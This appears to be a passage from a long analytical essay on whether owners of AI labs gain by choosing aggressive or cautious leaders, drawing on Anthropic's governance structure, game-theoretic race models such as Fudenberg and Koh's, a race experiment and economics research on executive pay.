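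Anthropic's founders decide by majority how to vote their joint share, with one vote each, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Dario Amodei therefore has less personal control than Zuckerberg or Musk. If the founders cannot reach a majority, their votes generally follow those of the ordinary shareholders (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

The trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, it can only elect and remove directors, who would then have to act. The trust may also be unable to count on the directors in all four of its seats. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, it nominates the seventh director but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Amodei's sister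 Daniela, Anthropic's president, sits on that committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. If the founders blocked every candidate hostile to Amodei, the trust could be sure of only three of the seven votes when trying to replace him.

The trust also left a seat empty after one of its directors resigned in May 2026, and it was still vacant that October (loops 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). Under the rules at that time, the chief executive could usually break a tied vote.

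In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic hoped that the trust would give its leaders reasons to check new models for catastrophic risks instead of putting being first to market above everything else. Its argument was about harm to the public, who have no contract with the company and so cannot bargain over the risks it takes. An owner who wanted to prevent that harm would want a careful leader even if rivals did not respond to the choice.

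The same document argues that Anthropic can encourage a "race to the top", the company's phrase for competitors copying one another's safety practices, only if it is technically and commercially strong. Its founders evidently think about how rivals will respond. But they were already running the company when they designed the trust, and the board they sat on chose the first trustees.

### How a tilt towards racing could arise without anyone intending it

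A lab can end up with an aggressive leader even if its owners weren't looking for one. People who think a project is safe are more likely to found it or join it. Suppose qualified researchers' estimates of the chance of disaster are spread evenly between 0 and 40%, and only those who put it below 10% will work at a lab. The average estimate is 20% among all researchers but 5% among those at the lab. If the lab then chooses its leader from its own staff, that person will think disaster is unlikely, even if the board never asks about it.

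The effect can be stronger for founders, because a new lab needs only one group to go ahead. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) called this the unilateralist's curse. If ten groups could each start a dangerous project and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one starts it is about 65%.

AI labs do not fit this account neatly, because some of the people who worry most about AI are building it. Amodei and his colleagues left one lab over safety and founded another. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. But Hubinger, quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, also said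 that Anthropic was trying its best, and he has not resigned.

Hubinger and Coxon seem to disagree more about whether working at Anthropic makes things better than about how dangerous the technology is. Labs may therefore attract people who trust their own side more than its rivals. Such people have high enmity in the race model, because a careless rival's success looks to them almost as bad as a disaster, and leaders with higher enmity choose lower safety levels in that model. A founder could be very worried about AI and still race, because the worry is mostly about what would happen if someone else got there first.

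Promotion can similarly favour overconfident leaders in larger organisations. In *Overconfidence, CEO Selection, and Corporate Governance*, Goel and Thakor (2008) model managers who compete to become chief executive by running projects whose results the board can see. Overconfident managers underestimate risk and so choose riskier projects. Some of these projects fail badly, but they also tend to produce the best results, and the board promotes on results.

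A simple example, not from their paper, shows how strong this effect can be. Nine careful managers each run a project that is certain to earn 10, while a bold one runs a project that earns 20 or nothing with equal probability. The bold manager's project is no better on average, but a board that promotes whoever earned most will choose that manager half the time. If three of the ten managers are bold, the board will choose one of them seven times out of eight.

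In Goel and Thakor's model, a board can gain by promoting an overconfident manager. A chief executive who dislikes risk may turn down good projects, so some overconfidence raises the firm's value, but the board fires leaders who have far too much or far too little. The theory does not explain why Zuckerberg or Amodei runs a lab, because neither won a promotion contest. It fits research managers better, because one who gambles on a large training run and succeeds is likely to be put in charge of the next one.

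Competition between firms can also favour leaders with distorted aims. In Kyle and Wang's (1997) model, investment funds gain from hiring overconfident traders. An overconfident trader trades heavily, a rational opponent holds back, and the overconfident trader can earn more as a result. So markets will not necessarily drive out such traders, even if the funds hired them by accident.

*What to Maximize if You Must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) generalised the point by proving that in almost every game, some distortion of a player's aims benefits the player because of how the others respond. If the more successful players multiply, the population will not settle on players who simply maximise their own payoffs. The helpful distortion can go in either direction. Where rivals respond to caution with caution, as in the race model, the same process should spread cautious leaders.

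That changes if labs survive by beating their rivals instead of by doing well for their owners. In the price example, hiring a soft manager helped the owner but helped the rival more. With a price-cutter who put a weight of 0.5 on profit, the owner would have earned 78, compared with 100 from an ordinary manager, but the rival would have earned 69. An investor who backed whichever firm was ahead would have chosen the price-cutter.

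In the race model, the leader with an enmity of 2 also won more races than the fully safe leader but earned the owner less. If researchers and money go to whichever lab is in front, labs with aggressive leaders could grow at the expense of the others, even though their owners would have done better with cautious leaders. The danger aggressive leaders add does not show up in their results until a disaster happens.

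This process has had little time to work on the handful of labs, most of which are less than fifteen years old, and Anthropic's growth is evidence that it hasn't worked so far. According to Observer, the company is widely seen as a safer alternative to its competitors, yet investors raised its valuation from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $350 billion that November.

### What investors choose

Investors could reply that they chose these leaders when they decided whom to fund. Founders compete for funding with their plans, and Fershtman and Judd found that choosing among such proposals can have the same effect as writing a contract. An investor who prefers one founder to another because of how competitors will react would be delegating strategically, even without the right to dismiss anyone.

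Some funders did have rivals in mind. In a 2015 email made public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman told Musk that if somebody was bound to develop advanced AI, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Musk became OpenAI's largest early donor, and he has often said he thought Google's Larry Page was not taking the dangers seriously enough. He was choosing between leaders partly on their attitude to safety, but he wanted a careful lab to develop advanced AI before Google, which is different from expecting Google to respond by taking more care.

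Microsoft's reasons for investing in OpenAI in 2019 were more commercial. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, had warned Nadella and Bill Gates by email that Microsoft was years behind its competitors in large-scale machine learning, and Nadella forwarded the email to explain why he wanted the deal. According to 中国企业家杂志, Gates had doubts because he wanted a research assistant that could read books and explain scientific ideas, and OpenAI's game-playing programs and its robot hand that solved a Rubik's cube had not impressed him. Both men were judging what OpenAI's technology could do for Microsoft, and Altman's appetite for risk does not appear in either account.

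Some of Anthropic's first backers gave its caution as a reason for investing. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had warned about AI for years, led its first large funding round in 2021. He has since said that he was glad to see a lab focused on safety, but that it also added to the spread of the technology. The second remark suggests he was not confident that a careful lab would slow its rivals.

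Anthropic's prospectus warned that the company could delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose, so the investors who bought about $81 billion of shares in its November 2026 public offering knew that its leaders might put safety ahead of profit. They may have wanted a cautious company, or they may have wanted a fast-growing one and accepted the caution. Many investors own shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and so have not chosen between the two companies' leaders.

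Investors might reward a leader's effect on rivals without reasoning about strategic delegation. If caution at one lab does make the others more careful, and that raises the lab's expected profit, investors who look only at expected profit will pay more for its shares. The same would be true of an aggressive founder whose rivals gave up. But investors would have to predict how rivals would respond, and so much else affects a lab's future that a small difference in rivals' behaviour could easily have no visible effect on the share price.

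A board will face the choice of leader more directly when a founder leaves. Once most of Anthropic's founders have gone, their special share will disappear, and The Standard reports that the directors will then serve staggered three-year terms. If the trust still elects most of the directors, they will have to find a chief executive who did not found the company, and competitors will also be able to study the candidates' records.

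## How rivals respond to a lab that races or holds back

The case for an aggressive leader depends on rivals backing down, and the case for a cautious one depends on rivals holding back too, so a board needs to know how rivals would respond.

### Four kinds of race

Suppose that a lab can only race or hold back. The rival's best replies then give four kinds of race, which game theorists know by these names:

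| Kind of race | Rival's best reply to a lab that races | Rival's best reply to a lab that holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race | Race |
| Stag hunt | Race | Hold back |
| Chicken | Hold back | Race |
| Harmony | Hold back | Hold back |

The owner gains from a leader who is certain to race only in a game of chicken. The research race with a prize of 100 and costs of 60 was a game of chicken, because a lab that dropped out saved its costs. In a prisoner's dilemma the rival races whatever the leader is like, and in a harmony game it holds back anyway. In a stag hunt, an aggressive leader starts a race that both labs could have avoided. A cautious leader is useful there, because if one lab holds back, the other does best to hold back too.

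*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, argues that AI labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, as many people assume, only if the chance of disaster is low. In its model, two equally matched sides each choose whether to build a superintelligent AI. The winner takes something from the loser unless it loses control of its AI, in which case both suffer a disaster.

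If the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, building alone becomes worse than both sides holding back once the chance of disaster passes 10%. At 20%, a side that builds alone gains 1 with probability 0.8 and loses 9 with probability 0.2, which averages −1, while both sides get 0 if they hold back. But if the other side is certain to build, holding back averages −2.6 and building averages −1.8, so building is better. The race is therefore a stag hunt, in which each side does best to hold back if the other holds back and to build if the other builds.

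This is because, in this model, holding back does nothing to lower the danger from the other side's AI. The post's author told a reader that the result can change if the loser's AI could also cause the disaster. Holding back then removes one source of danger, and at high enough risk the game becomes a harmony game.

### Two labs that must decide when to stop

A real lab repeatedly decides whether to continue. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can each stop developing a dangerous technology at any moment. A firm that stops cannot restart, because rebuilding its teams and equipment would cost too much. It keeps earning from the technology it already has, but earns less as its rival improves. Until both firms have stopped, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. The risk depends only on the more advanced firm's technology.

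When each firm sees immediately that the other has stopped, and both are known to respond sensibly, both stop if the danger eventually outweighs the profit from further progress. Each knows that if it stops at that point, the other will too. Competition can still take them further than a firm with no serious rival would go. With the numbers from one of the paper's examples, a firm whose rival had made no progress would stop when the danger reached about 0.43 per unit of time, while two firms with equal progress could go on until it reached 0.80.

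Outsiders may not learn quickly that a lab has stopped racing. Until they do, that lab loses customers to its rival and still faces the danger the rival creates. Each lab therefore prefers to stop second, and if news travels slowly enough, both may race forever even though each would rather both stopped.

### A rival that might never stop

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm may be a never-stopping type, which keeps developing whatever its rival does, and that an ordinary firm doesn't know which type it faces. In the paper's numerical example, a firm's own development raises its profit at a rate (α) of 0.5 per unit of time, and its rival's development lowers that profit at a rate (β) of 0.25. Firms discount future profit at a rate (r) of 0.1, the danger of disaster (λ) is 1, and news that a firm has stopped takes two units of time on average to arrive.

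If both firms race forever, each firm's profit grows at a rate of 0.25, while discounting and danger reduce its expected value at a rate of 1.1. The total expected value is therefore 1/(1.1 − 0.25), or 1.18 times the firm's current profit per unit of time. If one firm stops and the other never does, the profit of the firm that stopped shrinks at a rate of 0.25, and the total falls to 1/(1.1 + 0.25), or 0.74 times current profit. The table shows these and the other possible results, recalculated from the paper's formulas.

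| What happens | Worth to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 10 |
| The rival has stopped, and the firm races on until it hears, then stops | 5.45 |
| The firm stops, and the rival stops when it hears | 3.24 |
| Both firms race until disaster | 1.18 |
| The firm stops, and the rival never does | 0.74 |

A firm that is sure its rival will never stop should race, because its payoff is 1.18 if it races and 0.74 if it stops. Racing is the better choice whatever the numbers, so long as the firm profits from its own progress, because stopping gives up that progress without making the rival's any less dangerous.

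If the rival might stop, the best choice depends on how likely that is. Suppose two ordinary firms each plan to stop today. Either firm could instead race until it learns that the other has stopped. If the rival is ordinary, this lowers the firm's payoff by 4.55, from 10 to 5.45. If the rival is a type that never stops, it raises the firm's payoff by 0.44. The firm sticks to the plan only if it thinks there is at least an 8.7% chance that the rival is ordinary. Below that threshold, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

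A firm needs more trust in its rival to stop first than to stop when it expects the rival to stop on the same day. Stopping first yields 3.24 if the rival is ordinary and 0.74 if it isn't, compared with 1.18 if both race forever, so it is worthwhile only if the chance that the rival is ordinary exceeds 17.4%. Between the two thresholds, ordinary firms could either stop immediately or race until disaster, and neither firm would be making a mistake given what it expected of the other.

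Above 17.4%, Fudenberg and Koh put an upper limit on the chance that two ordinary firms race forever. If each firm thinks the other has a 50% chance of being ordinary, the limit is about 4.4%. But then there is only a 25% chance that both firms are ordinary. Otherwise, at least one firm races until disaster strikes, so the overall chance of disaster is at least 75%.

These thresholds are illustrations, not estimates for AI labs. If a unit of time is a year, a danger of 1 means a 63% chance of disaster in any year in which a firm keeps developing. The numbers also violate the paper's condition that the discount rate exceed α − β, although the payoffs remain finite. A discount rate of 0.3 meets the condition and raises the thresholds to 19% and 47%. If the discount rate stays at 0.1 but the danger falls to 0.6, there is a single threshold of about 38%. A less dangerous technology can therefore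 require more trust, because ordinary firms lose less by racing.

Faster news that a rival has stopped doesn't always help. With faster news, a firm that stops first loses less, since an ordinary rival follows sooner, but a firm that waits for proof that its rival has stopped also loses less. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8.3% chance that the other is ordinary. If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average, the firms can still stop together on an agreed date. If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium ends in disaster, because each firm prefers to wait for proof. If it takes less than 0.56 units, a firm would be willing to stop first.

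The firms in this model have no separate owners, so applying it to the choice of leaders is an inference. If an owner's leader is known never to stop, an ordinary rival races too, and the owner gets 1.18. With an ordinary leader, the owner could get 10 if the rival was also ordinary and both stopped. The reckless leader therefore loses the owner most of the lab's value and makes disaster certain.

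An owner could gain a lot by appointing a leader who was certain to stop immediately, if rivals understood this from the appointment. An ordinary rival would get 1.67 by racing alone and 10 by stopping, so it would stop. The appointment would be better for the owner than racing to disaster if there was more than a 4.7% chance that the rival was ordinary. But if the rival doubted the leader's intentions and waited for news that the lab had stopped, the threshold would be 17.4% again.

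### What would make a rival yield

In the example above, a lab that stops does not reduce the danger while its rival keeps racing. An appendix to *Racing to Ruin* lets the danger grow with the number of firms still developing, but it proves only a limit on how far the technology advances when firms see each other stop immediately and neither is a type that never stops. It does not work out a lab's best reply to a rival that is certain to race.

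Putting different dangers into the same formulas gives that reply, though the paper does not do this calculation. Against a rival that never stops, racing adds α (0.5 in the example) to a lab's profit growth, so the lab should stop if doing so would cut the danger by more than α. The table below compares three cases in which each lab either stops now or never stops.

| | Danger is 1 if one or both labs race | Danger is 0.7 for each lab that races | Danger is 0.45 if one races and 1 if both do |
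|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Lab races, rival stops | 1.67 | 3.33 | 20 |
| Lab stops, rival races | 0.74 | 0.95 | 1.25 |
| Both race | 1.18 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| Kind of race | Stag hunt | Harmony | Chicken |

In the middle column, a lab yields to a rival that is certain to race, because 0.95 is more than 0.80. But an owner who chooses a leader who never stops still does worse, getting 3.33 when two ordinary leaders would both have stopped and given each owner 10. A rival's retreat benefits the owner only if racing alone is worth more than both labs stopping.

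The last column meets that condition. If an owner appoints a leader who never stops, the rival does best to stop, and the owner gets 20. For this to happen, racing alone must be fairly safe, but a second racing lab must add more danger than the first did. That could be the case if a lab racing alone would test its systems properly but two close competitors would both skip tests. It seems less likely if the danger comes mainly from what the technology can do.

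Rivals are also more likely to give up if racing is expensive. The firms in *Racing to Ruin* pay nothing for development, whereas AI labs spend enormous sums on it. If racing cost each lab more than about 0.48 per unit of time, nearly half of its current profit, a lab whose rival was certain to race would do better to stop, even if danger depended only on the leading lab. But with a danger of 1, the remaining lab would still get less than 2, so its owner would have done far better if both had stopped.

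A leader who is slow to stop, but not certain to race forever, could have a different advantage. Fudenberg and Koh find that when firms see each other's decisions immediately, the firm that stops second does better than the one that stops first. If the profit from being slightly ahead is large enough, one firm may stop early because it knows the other will soon follow. An owner could gain from a leader whom rivals expect to stop second, provided that leader really would stop, because a rival that doubted this would have less reason to stop first.

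*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary paper that has not been peer reviewed, describes a simpler kind of yielding. Two labs improve their systems over time, and the first to release takes the larger share of the market. Once one lab has released, the other gains nothing by hurrying, so it waits as long as a monopolist would. With a first-mover share of 60%, a discount rate of 0.1 and quality that rises from zero toward 1, the first lab would release at a quality of about 0.51 and the second at 0.91.

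These figures apply Qi's formulas to round numbers. They suggest that an owner might want a leader who releases early, so that the rival stops rushing. But the owner's lab would then release an unfinished system. The result also depends on the labs competing only once. A lab that has just lost a release race and expects another within months may rush more.

### When labs can slow down instead of stopping

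AI labs can slow down without closing their research departments, as can the firms modeled in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In that model, the danger begins only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. Firms can keep the danger at zero by pacing, which means advancing exactly as fast as safety research.

Suppose that safety research moves at half the firms' maximum speed, that a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2, and that its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 1. The level of danger beyond the safety line then determines what the firms do:

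- Below 0.5, both firms earn more by racing than by pacing together, and racing is the only equilibrium of the two.
- Between 0.5 and 1, both prefer to pace together, but each should race if the other does.
- Above 1, a firm in front gains by pacing for a while, even if its rival is certain to race.

The middle range is a stag hunt. In the paper's example, a firm with a small lead could pace until its rival caught up, then race. Against a rival that always raced, this would earn it 0.3396 times its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it raced from the start. The loss is only about 1.5%, so even a small chance that the rival would also pace might make waiting worthwhile.

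Above 1, the front firm holds back, but only temporarily. Because it is more advanced, it can keep the danger at zero until its rival catches up. If the rival then keeps racing, the front firm should race too, since holding back no longer prevents the danger.

A trailing lab would not need an aggressive leader to benefit from this. In the pacing equilibrium, it always races to catch up, because its progress makes the front lab more willing to wait and adds no danger until it reaches the front. Its leader's character matters once the two labs are level. With a danger of 1.2 and a discount rate of 3, an ordinary leader would pace too, which is worth 0.40 to each lab, while a never-stopping leader would start a race worth 0.31.

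Pacing in the middle range can depend on a threat that if one firm breaks away, the other will race forever. A leader known to keep pacing whatever the rival did could not make that threat, and the rival might take advantage. An owner would want a leader who holds back while the rival does but would otherwise race, much like the leader with an enmity of 0.5 in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues.

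The threat is weaker if rivals learn of a lab's progress only after a delay, when it deploys a system. With the numbers above and a constant danger of 0.6, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is less than about 0.09 units of time. At a danger of 0.9 the limit rises to 0.61, and above 1 there is no limit. These limits come from applying the paper's formula to a constant danger, and the unit of time doesn't correspond to a particular number of months.

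Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example by letting outside evaluators work inside the lab. Such access might help an owner more than the choice of leader, because rivals that can see a lab's unreleased systems rely less on its chief executive's reputation to judge whether the lab has slowed down.

### What players did in an experimental race

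*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people respond to a competitor. Participants recruited online played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round both players chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and also earned them more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player in front at the end won 100 points, which the players shared if they tied.

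A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the task. The chance of this rose with the proportion of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Before the race, each participant did a standard test of their willingness to take risks.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make players choose Safe more often, and that people who liked risk would choose Unsafe more often. But players behaved about the same at a maximum risk of 60% as at 90%, and their results on the risk test did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, so the remaining findings are exploratory.

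The opponent's previous move was the strongest predictor of whether a player chose Unsafe. When two players were level and one had just chosen Safe, that player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. Position in the race mattered less. When both had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step ahead, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). When the player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe instead rose with each step ahead.

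The paper's title therefore emphasises falling behind more than the data justify. The evidence that players matched their opponents is stronger, and it favours the view that aggression provokes aggression. But each choice in the game depended on all the play before it, so the researchers warn against reading the figures as the effect of one move on the next.

The rules also gave players a reason to match an unsafe opponent. Against an opponent who always chose Unsafe, a player who always chose Safe would earn 5.4 points on average. Always choosing Unsafe would earn 61 points at a maximum risk of 10%, 27 at 60% and 6.8 at 90%. These averages follow from the published payoffs but do not appear in the paper. Because matching would earn more even at the highest risk, the experiment can't show whether people would yield when yielding earned more points.

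In the experiment, a player who fell behind also could not suffer a setback, whereas a losing AI lab could still be harmed by the winner's mistakes. The participants were members of the public playing for small sums, with no board, investors or thousands of employees to answer to. The experiment offers some support for matching in a two-player race, but little evidence of how far a particular chief executive would go.

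### How AI labs have responded to each other

Recent events at the labs also look more like matching than yielding. According to Qi, Sam Altman declared a "Code Red" inside OpenAI in December 2025 because Google's Gemini had overtaken ChatGPT on important tests, and he moved resources from planned products to respond faster. OpenAI tried harder when it fell behind, whereas models of discouraged laggards predict that a firm far enough behind will do less. The gap could have been too small to discourage OpenAI, since close competitors work hardest in those models. The episode concerned product quality, so it doesn't show that OpenAI did less safety work.

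Two months later, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, explained that holding back alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rival labs kept going. A firm in *Racing to Ruin* reasons the same way when it expects its rival never to stop. Kaplan's explanation suggests that people who worry about the danger may still match a racer, and that Anthropic did not expect its own restraint to slow the others much.

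Lab leaders have also said they would hold back if others did. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would too. He answered "I think so", and Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world. Fudenberg and Koh, who quote the exchange, take it to mean that each firm would slow down only if its rivals did. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

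These answers fit both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma, because players in either game would say they prefer restraint by everyone to a race by everyone. The games differ in whether a leader would pause if the others had already paused and nobody could punish the lab for continuing. Hassabis's answer comes close to addressing this, but supporting a pause in public is much easier for a leader than pausing.

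In September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to slow the development of new capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh write that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. ANI reported that month in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* that Amodei proposed outside evaluators working inside labs, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match this.

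OpenAI's promise is the clearest sign in these events of a rival responding to caution with caution. It came quickly and concerned a measure that, according to the theory, should help labs trust each other. But letting evaluators in does not slow a lab down by itself, and Amodei's proposal for the pace of development required companies to act together. A better test of what an owner could gain from a cautious leader would have been one lab slowing down on its own and a competitor then doing the same.

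Rivals might also have had other reasons to agree. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement urging the US government to support international work on tools for slowing development, so lab leaders already faced pressure from their own staff. Critics whom Fudenberg and Koh cite warn that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in front. A leader who wanted that protection would welcome a slowdown even without caring about safety, and even if an aggressive competitor had proposed it.

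## What experiments and company data show about delegation

Several things could explain each episode at the AI labs, and we can't observe what would have happened under a different chief executive. Economists have studied delegation where comparisons are easier, in experiments with volunteers playing owners and managers and in data on listed companies. The theory predicts that owners will give managers goals that differ from their own when rivals can see them do it, and that rivals will then respond in ways that benefit the owner.

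### Owners who turned down the sales bonus

Huck, Müller and Normann (2004), in *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*, tested Fershtman and Judd's prediction that when firms compete by choosing how much to produce, owners will reward managers for sales. The 72 participants, mostly business and economics students in Berlin, each played an owner or a manager for the whole session. Two firms sold the same product at a price of 60 minus their total output, and production cost nothing. At the start of each of 15 "years", each owner chose between a contract that rewarded only profit and one that added a sales bonus. Everyone saw both choices, and each manager then chose an output of 16, 20, 24 or 28 units.

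If both owners choose the profit contract, each manager should produce 20 units and each owner should earn 400. If only one owner offers the bonus, that owner's manager should produce 28 units and the other manager should cut back to 16. The owner offering the bonus should then earn 448 and the other 256. The second owner would do better to offer the bonus too, so both should end up offering it and earning 288 each. These payoffs are calculated from the price formula, and the students saw them in rounded tables.

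The students behaved differently. The table shows how often owners chose the bonus and what managers produced when only one of them had it.

| | Theory | Same rival throughout | New rival each year, four output decisions a year | New rival each year, one output decision a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners' choices that were the bonus | 100% | 17.8% | 16.1% | 26.7% |
| Output of the manager with the bonus | 28 | 24.3 | 23.9 | 26.3 |
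| Output of the manager without it | 16 | 23.0 | 21.5 | 20.6 |

Under the price formula, an owner who alone offers the bonus gains only if the other manager cuts output from 20 to about 18, but managers without the bonus produced more than 20 on average. When the same two firms met throughout, an owner who alone offered the bonus earned 293 points on average, while two owners with profit-minded managers earned roughly 420 each, estimated from their managers' average output. Owners therefore had good reason to avoid the bonus, and in the version with a new rival each year and four output decisions, none of them chose it in the last five years.

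Huck and colleagues suggest that managers in the weaker position disliked earning less than the other side and were willing to give up money to prevent it. Under the price formula, this cost little. Against a rival producing 24 units, a profit-minded manager does best by producing 18, which earns the firm 324. Producing 23 lowers that to 299 but cuts the rival firm's profit from 432 to 312. The managers with the bonus also produced less than their contracts gave them reason to.

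Some of the owners' restraint may have been ordinary cooperation, which is common in prisoner's dilemma experiments. But cooperation usually declines as such experiments go on, and here owners chose the profit contract more often over time in two of the three versions. The bonus was least unpopular where managers made one decision a year and then faced someone new. In that version, an owner who offered it alone lost about 8%, by a rough calculation from average outputs. This was less than in the other two versions, so owners had less reason to avoid it.

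The experiment was small. The fixed-rival version had six markets, each of the other versions had three sessions of eight people, and both owners chose the bonus in only 13 of the recorded cases. Owners could choose only one size of bonus, and no contract penalised sales, so they could not try making a manager softer than themselves. That might have helped an owner if rivals respond to toughness by refusing to yield. Huck and colleagues also wondered whether the theory would do better with firms whose costs differed, since managers might accept an unequal result more readily when one firm had an obvious advantage.

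### Delegates in bargaining

In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Proposers received a larger share when they made the offer through a delegate, whether they had to use one or chose to. A commitment to be tough can't explain this gain, because the proposer moves first and the offer is binding even without a delegate.

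According to Huck and colleagues' summary, responders may have been less willing to refuse a bad offer because refusing would also have hurt the delegate. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, later found a related effect, that people punished an unfair decision less when someone had delegated it, even though they understood why it had been delegated. An owner might therefore gain from letting a chief executive make unpopular decisions, whatever the chief executive's character.

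The result for responders bears more directly on the dispute about unseen contracts. Koçkesen and Ok had argued that rivals should assume an agent's unseen contract is tough. Fershtman and Gneezy found that responders got a smaller share when proposers couldn't see their delegates' contracts, because proposers expected those delegates to accept worse offers.

If rival labs reasoned like these proposers, a board that replaced a founder with a little-known professional manager would intimidate them less, even if it had privately told the manager to be ruthless. To avoid this, the board would have to choose someone rivals already knew was tough. But bargaining over a fixed sum is very different from a research race, and rivals can learn much more from a chief executive's past than these proposers knew about a delegate.

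### What companies reward their executives for

Company data, by contrast, involve real stakes and experienced managers, but owners choose pay for many reasons, and researchers have to infer which one applied. A board might reward revenue to frighten a rival, or because revenue measures a chief executive's work more fairly when costs move unpredictably.

In *Executive Compensation, Strategic Competition, and Relative Performance Evaluation*, Aggarwal and Samwick (1999) argued that owners who want gentler competition should let managers' pay rise when rivals do well, and more so in competitive industries. Standard theory recommends paying managers for beating competitors, since that removes the effect of industry-wide luck, but Aggarwal and Samwick argued that such pay would also encourage managers to start price wars. In their data, pay was more closely tied to rivals' performance where competition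 was stronger.

The finding is a correlation between types of firm and types of pay, and other differences between the firms could explain it. For example, if a board doesn't adjust pay for luck, a good year for the industry will raise both the chief executive's pay and rivals' profits. Kedia (2006) made a similar comparison across industries. *Delegation with complements and substitutes* (Potters and Yang, 2019) reports that she found pay depended more on sales and less on profit where firms' actions were strategic substitutes than where they were complements, as the theory predicts. But neither her study nor the one above used an outside change in the rules to separate strategic delegation from other explanations, or measured whether rivals backed off.

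*Crushing the Competition* (Bongioanni, Pellegrino and Shen, 2025) examines more than 350,000 executive pay contracts at listed US companies from 2006 to 2021. The number of companies that tied part of executives' pay to outperforming other firms rose from fewer than 200 in 2006 to more than 550 in 2017. Such pay gives managers a reason to harm competitors, the opposite of what Aggarwal and Samwick thought owners would want.

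Relative pay makes up a small part of most contracts. About 90% of performance goals set a target for the firm alone. In 2021, around 40% of the companies that used relative pay compared themselves only with broad indices such as the S&P 500, which include many firms they don't compete with. A manager can do little to lower the S&P 500 by cutting prices. Bongioanni and colleagues used a model of competition to estimate that the contracts lowered profits by about 0.1% a year and raised consumers' gains by about the same proportion. These estimates come from simulations that assume managers respond to their contracts as modeled. Firms may also have adopted relative pay without considering how rivals would react.

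When contracts do name competitors, managers seem to respond. In *Relative Performance Evaluation and Strategic Peer‐Harming Disclosures*, Bloomfield, Heinle and Timmermans found that firms that pay their chief executives more for outperforming other firms' shares routinely publish information that lowers those firms' share prices, sometimes naming the firms. The prices did not recover, which suggests the information was accurate. A lab leader with a similar incentive might publicise flaws in a competitor's system, and the public could benefit from knowing about them.

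### A rule that made pay visible

Bloomfield found the best evidence that owners choose incentives with rivals in mind. From 2006, US regulators required listed companies to explain in detail how they paid their top executives. Few companies had volunteered this information before, and rivals had little reason to trust those that had. If owners use pay to influence rivals, they should have started rewarding revenue once rivals could read the contracts, mainly in industries where an aggressive competitor makes others hold back.

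In his doctoral dissertation, *Compensation Disclosures and the Weaponization of Executive Pay*, Bloomfield (2018) found that in industries he classified as strategic substitutes, about 15% of firms had rewarded executives for revenue before the rule, and roughly another 10% started in their first year under it. More than 15% of firms with above-median market shares started doing so, compared with less than 7% of the rest. Companies whose financial year ended in December came under the rule a year before the others, and they also changed their pay a year earlier. Bloomfield found nothing similar in industries he classified as strategic complements.

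Bloomfield also found that a firm that began to reward revenue spent about 5% more on production, whether or not outsiders could see the contract. After the disclosure rule, firms in the strategic-substitutes industries spent 2.6% less on production when their competitors' use of revenue pay was one standard deviation higher. Before the rule, he found no evidence that a firm's production depended on how its rivals paid their executives. This is a rare measurement of rivals yielding, and it agrees with Katz's argument that rivals have no reason to yield to a contract they can't see.

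*Compensation disclosures and strategic commitment* (Bloomfield, 2021), the version later published in a finance journal, reported that the change in pay coincided with higher production spending and lower profit margins. The same thing happened in the quantity example when both owners hired aggressive managers.

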